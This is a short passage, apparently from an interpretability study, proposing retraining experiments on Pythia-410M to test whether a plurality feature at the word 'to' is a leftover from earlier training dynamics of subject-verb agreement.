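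The plurality feature at "to" could be left over from earlier in training if Pythia first passed the subject's number along from word to word and only later learned to fetch it directly from the subject. To test this, researchers could retrain Pythia-410M twice, suppressing number information at the words between subject and verb from step 512 in one run and from step 10,000 in the other. If agreement formed late in the first run and was unaffected in the second, the feature would probably be a leftover. The ten existing runs of Pythia-410M would show how much delay could occur by chance.
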